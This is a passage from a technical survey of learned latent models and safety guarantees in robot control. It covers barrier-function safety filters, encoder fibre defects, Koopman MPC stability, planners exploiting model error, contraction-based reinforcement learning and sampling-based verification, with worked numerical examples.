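In many applications, a robot must avoid certain states but does not need to converge. A safety filter changes a proposed action when it would lead towards an unsafe state. The filter uses a barrier function φ, which is positive in the safe region. It allows φ to fall at a rate of at most α·φ, so φ falls more slowly as it approaches zero and never crosses it.

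The transfer argument works for φ much as it does for V. If the latent model has conjugacy error γ (in continuous time, a mismatch between velocities) and φ has Lipschitz constant L, then φ(E(x)) can drop to −Lγ/α on the real system but no lower. Lutkus and colleagues applied this to two cars on a plane. The encoder keeps the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading. A disturbance can push the controlled car at speeds up to 1, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter has to enforce a distance of 5 to guarantee 4.5. In simulation, the filter kept the required distance even though the disturbance always pushed the cars together and the original controller steered towards a collision.

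This works because the encoder keeps everything that safety depends on. If an unsafe physical state shares its latent state with a safe one, that latent state counts as unsafe in the proof. With the encoder that keeps only the pole's state, every latent state also corresponds to a physical state where the cart is beyond the end of the track, so no latent state counts as safe.

Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this ambiguity an encoder leaves. The set of physical states that share one latent state is called a fibre. Let h(x) be the true safety of a physical state, which is negative when the state is unsafe. Choose one reference state on each fibre. The fibre defect D is the largest amount by which h drops below its reference value among the states on that fibre that the system can reach. If φ never overstates the safety of the reference states, then

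h(x) ≥ φ(E(x)) − D ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

where the last D is the largest defect over all reachable fibres. The first margin pays for the model's error and the second for the information the encoder discards. Since the bound is negative, the filter has to enforce a barrier lowered by both margins before the system is provably safe.

They estimated both margins for learned cart-pole encoders with two latent coordinates. One variant was trained only to predict the latent dynamics and imitate an expert controller. The other was also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. Both variants used the same 40 recordings and 30 matched random seeds. True safety was h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres, so it reached zero at the ends of the track, 2 metres either side of the centre.

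| | Without position loss | With position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median fibre defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with an informative bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is informative here if φ somewhere exceeds the sum of the two margins. A defect of 0.803 means that two carts with the same latent state can differ by 1.6 metres in their distance from the centre of the track. Model error was, if anything, a misleading guide to which bounds were informative, since it was slightly higher on average for the encoders with informative bounds.

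The bound also depends on α, because the model-error margin, Lγ/α, shrinks as α grows. Of the 30 encoders trained with the position loss, only 3 had an informative bound with α = 1, but all 30 did with α = 8. The other variant had none at any α tested. The experiment compares what one could prove, not how the controllers behaved. One controller that failed to keep the cart on the track was excluded, and the remaining 59 all kept it on.

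If a hidden coordinate decays by itself, as detectability requires, the defect stays finite but may not be small. In another example by Mootz and colleagues, the observed coordinate stays at 0.5 and drives a hidden one, y, through dy/dt = 0.5 − a·y. True safety is 0.5 − 0.5y, and y settles at 0.5/a. The hidden coordinate is stable for any positive a, but if a is below 0.5, the system ends up unsafe while the latent barrier stays at 0.5.

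### Constant and proportional error bounds

The transfer theorem guarantees only a neighbourhood of the target because γ is a single number for the whole region. A bound that shrinks with the state gives true convergence. Let v be a weighted length of the latent state, and suppose the latent loop multiplies it by at most κ per step. The two kinds of bound give

v' ≤ κv + ε (constant error)

v' ≤ κv + cv = (κ + c)·v (proportional error)

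With κ = 0.95 and ε = 0.03, v may stay as large as 0.6 forever. With the same κ and c = 0.03, v shrinks by 2% per step and falls to a hundredth of its starting value in 228 steps. If c is above 0.05, the proof gives no guarantee.

A proportional bound requires zero error at the target, so the model must predict exactly that the system stays there. If the model has even a small constant error at the target, the controller can push the real system slightly away from the target at every step. In the capped LQR example, the error was 0.21·|x|, so c = 0.21, and the condition κ + c < 1 reproduces the limit of 0.79 on the model's closed-loop factor.

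*On the Exponential Stability of Koopman Model Predictive Control* (Shang, Cortés and Zheng, 2025) proves convergence of this kind for nonlinear systems. The latent state includes the physical state, so a small z implies a small x. The proof assumes that near the target the encoder's output is at most a fixed multiple of |x| and the one-step error, with the controller in the loop, is at most c·|x|. If c is small enough, the real system converges exponentially from every start near the target, under LQR and under MPC with a suitable final cost and constraint. The Lyapunov function is the optimal cost that the controller already computes. Each step lowers this cost in the model, and the proof shows that the prediction error raises it by a smaller amount. Two 2024 analyses, by Worthmann and colleagues and by de Jong and colleagues, established only practical stability, which means convergence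 to a neighbourhood of the target.

Shang and colleagues point out that enforcing a limit on c during training is difficult, so they suggest instead requiring the ratio of error to |x| to tend to zero as x does. This condition forces the model's linearisation at a balance point to match the true one. If the real system has an eigenvalue above 1 there, the transition matrix must have it too, which rules out a stability cap. Their experiment on an inverted pendulum fits this. The unstable mode of the true linearisation grows by about 6% per 0.02-second step, and the learned Koopman matrix has the same unstable eigenvalue, 1.061.

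The controller with learned features and an ordinary MPC based on a linearisation at the upright position both stabilised this pendulum. The ordinary MPC's cost was 0.13% higher from a nearby start and 9.2% higher from the farthest of three starts, so the learned features helped mainly at larger deviations.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Uncertainties for Koopman-Based Stabilization*, start from a Koopman model in which actions also multiply the latent state z. They bound the model's error by c₁·|z| + c₂·|u|, where u is the action, and call it crucial that this bound vanishes at the target. An error within this bound acts like an unknown matrix of limited size that multiplies the state and the action, and the controller must stabilise the system for every such matrix. Petersen's lemma replaces these infinitely many conditions with a single matrix inequality that a solver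 can handle.

The constants have to be estimated from data. In one earlier result that Lin and colleagues cite, the constants shrink in proportion to 1/√(δN), where N is the number of samples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Halving the constants takes four times as much data, and reducing δ from 10% to 1% with the constants unchanged takes ten times as much.

### Planners leave the training data

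All these theorems require the error to stay small at the states the controller actually produces. Model exploitation makes this condition hard to meet with a planner.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, derive what the planner's loss depends on. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u and D̂(u) the cost that the model predicts. The planner picks the plan û with the lowest predicted cost, while u* is the truly best plan. If g is the largest gap between D̂ and D over all candidates, then

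D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The middle step holds because the planner chose û over u*. The loss is therefore at most 2g, and You et al. show that it can reach 2g.

A small average error does not guarantee a small g. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, and the best one has a true cost of 1. The model is accurate to within 0.01 on 999 of them, but it predicts a cost of 0 for a plan whose true cost is 5. The average error is only about 0.015, yet the planner chooses the bad plan, which costs 4 more than the best one. An equally large error in the other direction, predicting 10 for the bad plan, would have done no harm because the planner would not have chosen it.

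In their experiments with MPC in a latent model, one-step validation error was essentially uncorrelated with success across random seeds, although success varied by 14 percentage points. A score for accuracy on states the planner could reach did track success. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues more narrowly that some optimised plans can leave the training data.

You et al. also claim that a fully linear predictor has no such deceptive plans, because its predicted cost has a single minimum. But that minimum can still be in the wrong place. In the capped LQR example, the linear model predicts that the plant will come to rest if the controller does nothing, but the real plant diverges.

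For a linear latent model with transition matrix A, they bound the error after H steps by

(1 + ‖A‖ + ‖A²‖ + … + ‖A^(H−1)‖)·(δ₀ + m·r)

Here δ₀ is the error on the training data, r is the greatest distance the plan goes from that data, and m measures how fast the error grows with this distance. The first factor is larger when the dynamics are non-normal. Over 16 steps, it is about 8 for a scaled rotation with radius 0.9 and about 486 for the 39-fold amplifier, which has the same spectral radius. A norm cap removes this increase but has no effect on m·r, which You and colleagues found to be the decisive term.

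They describe another drawback of non-normality, the "spectral tax", which is the predictive information an encoder must give up to keep its one-step error below a given limit. The tax is zero when the true transition operator is symmetric, and it rises as the operator's norm grows beyond its spectral radius. In the experiments, it did not determine which models controlled well, because training made the error on the data small anyway. As remedies, they propose collecting data in the regions that the planner exploits or adding a penalty to the predicted cost of plans that go there.

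### How much replanning helps

The obvious reply is that MPC rarely executes a whole plan, so an error late in the plan may never matter.

A simple plant shows how large the effect can be. Let the real system be x' = 1.2x + u and the model x' = 1.15x + u. The best plan under the model for reaching zero is to apply u = −1.15x once and then do nothing. On the real system, this leaves a deviation of 0.05x. Without further measurements, the deviation grows by 20% per step and exceeds its original size after 17 more steps. If the controller instead measures the state and replans at every step with the same model, each step reduces the deviation to a twentieth of its previous value.

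The proof by Shang and colleagues supports the reply. Their MPC plans 20 steps ahead in the pendulum experiment, but the stability condition, like the transfer theorem, involves only the one-step error. Replanning therefore makes the stability of the deployed loop a question of one-step error rather than accumulated error.

Replanning does not remove errors that recur in the same direction, as the capped LQR example showed, or keep the robot in states the training data covers. If model error makes a bad first action look good, the robot executes it, and the next plan starts from an unfamiliar state where the model may be worse. In experiments by Toso and colleagues, replanning compensated for poor models on CartPole but not on the two-legged Walker2D, where a few bad steps end in a fall.

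### Making the closed loop contract

Another approach is to train the closed loop to contract, with an unconstrained latent model or none at all. Contraction limits the effect of disturbances and modelling errors, and feedback can make even an open-loop unstable system contract.

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan et al., 2026) does this for legged robots. It trains a policy in simulation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, along with a second network that outputs a contraction metric M(x), the state-dependent weighting of distances introduced earlier. A loss term penalises every sampled state at which the weighted distance to the desired trajectory does not shrink fast enough. The metric network receives quantities available only in the simulator, such as the body's exact position and velocity. The policy receives only what the robot's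 sensors measure, and after training only the policy runs on the robot. Training with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel took about two hours on one desktop graphics card.

In the test, a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to do a handstand on a moving platform, within a circle of radius 0.8 metres. The comparison included plain PPO, TumblerNet (another learned controller) and RMA, which adapts to changes such as terrain and payload during operation. Zinage and colleagues give two different sets of failure rates.

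| Method | Failures in their results table | Failures in their text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% | 10% |
| RMA | 20% | 38% |
| PPO | 99% | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 100% | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with a fixed metric | 100% | not given |

The ranking is the same in both, and the discrepancy is too small to close the gap to the other methods. The last row fits the earlier point that some contracting systems need weights that vary with the state. In a wind tunnel, the real robot also kept its handstand within the circle at wind speeds up to 9.6 metres per second, although it had not been trained in such wind.

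The formal guarantee is weaker than the experimental evidence. Contraction at rate α requires the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix to be negative, and Zinage and colleagues derive an upper bound on that eigenvalue. The matrix's definition adds α, but the final bound subtracts it. As printed, the bound would certify the system dx/dt = 0, whose trajectories never converge to one another. With the sign corrected, the bound is always positive, because all its other terms are norms, so it cannot certify any system. The robot's performance does not depend on this theorem, but the claim that the method is certified does. Zinage and colleagues also restrict the guarantee to the states covered in training and assume that the robot never leaves them.

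Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, argue that adding a contraction penalty to the reward does not show that the resulting policy contracts. They instead use the reward 1/(1 + e), where e is the squared tracking error weighted by the metric M. If some contracting policy exists, then the policy that maximises this reward makes the tracking error converge to zero. To see why, let c = 1 − reward be the cost of a state, let the contracting policy multiply c by at most q < 1 per step, and let g be the discount factor.

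1. The contracting policy's total discounted cost from a state s is at most c(s)·(1 + gq + g²q² + …) = c(s)/(1 − gq). The optimal total W(s) is no larger.
2. The optimal total satisfies W(s) = c(s) + g·W(s'), where s' is the next state. By step 1, c(s) is at least (1 − gq)·W(s), so W(s') ≤ q·W(s).
3. W therefore shrinks by the factor q at every step. Since c(s) ≤ W(s), the cost and the tracking error tend to zero.

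W serves as a Lyapunov function here. The cost itself may first rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − gq), which is about 20 for g = 0.99 and q = 0.96. Cho and colleagues prove that the cost shrinks at every step if g is below 1/q − 1. For q = 0.96 that limit is about 0.04, far below the discount factors in normal use, so in practice the guarantee does not rule out an overshoot.

The result holds for an exactly optimal policy, but PPO only approximates one. It also assumes that the metric comes from the true dynamics, whereas Cho and colleagues learn the metric from an approximate model. They report that their method tracked paths better than the methods they compared it with, in simulations ranging from a four-dimensional car to a ten-dimensional quadrotor. They also tested it on a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot.

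### Sampled checks and verification over a region

Lutkus and colleagues computed every number in the cart-pole case from a finite set of states, evaluating the conjugacy error and the Lyapunov inequality on grids and estimating the regions from simulated trajectories. They state that this only illustrates how to apply the theorem and does not rigorously verify the cart-pole's stability. Mootz and colleagues give the same warning about their estimates.

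Checking a grid of points can prove a result for the whole region if the checked quantity cannot change much between them. Suppose the mismatch between the two loops changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and an uncertainty of 0.001 in γ is acceptable. Every state must then lie within 0.0001 of a grid point. A box with sides of 0.2 needs about 2 million points in two dimensions and 16 trillion in four.

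Lutkus and colleagues work in the latent space because verifying the Lyapunov inequality for the latent loop needs only the two-dimensional grid. The conjugacy error, however, is a maximum over physical states, so its grid still has four dimensions, and compression does not reduce the computation for that part of the proof.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers work without a grid, using the networks' formulas to try either to prove that no state in the region violates an inequality or to find one that does. Lutkus and colleagues say these tools need too much computation to be practical for complex systems with many dimensions. Matrix inequalities, like the one that makes recurrent equilibrium networks contract, cover every state, but only for models with the right structure. Lin and colleagues' inequality also covers a whole region, provided that the error constants are correct.

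If 100,000 random states show no violation, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 states drawn the same way would show one. This bound does not apply to the states a planner visits, because the planner does not draw them at random and can steer towards the few that fail.

Cho and colleagues guarantee, with a chosen probability, a limit on the average tracking error on a new trajectory. They measure the model's largest error on each of a set of trajectories held out of training, and use a high quantile of these errors as the disturbance bound. For 95% confidence, the method needs at least 19 held-out trajectories, because with fewer the quantile is infinite. The new trajectory must also be statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones, a condition that a change of terrain or task can break.

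Lutkus and colleagues and Mootz and colleagues both assume in their analyses that the encoder receives the physical state. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from camera images to future work. With a camera, the conjugacy error would have to account for every image that each physical state can produce, under any lighting and background, and an SMT solver would need a formula for how those images arise.
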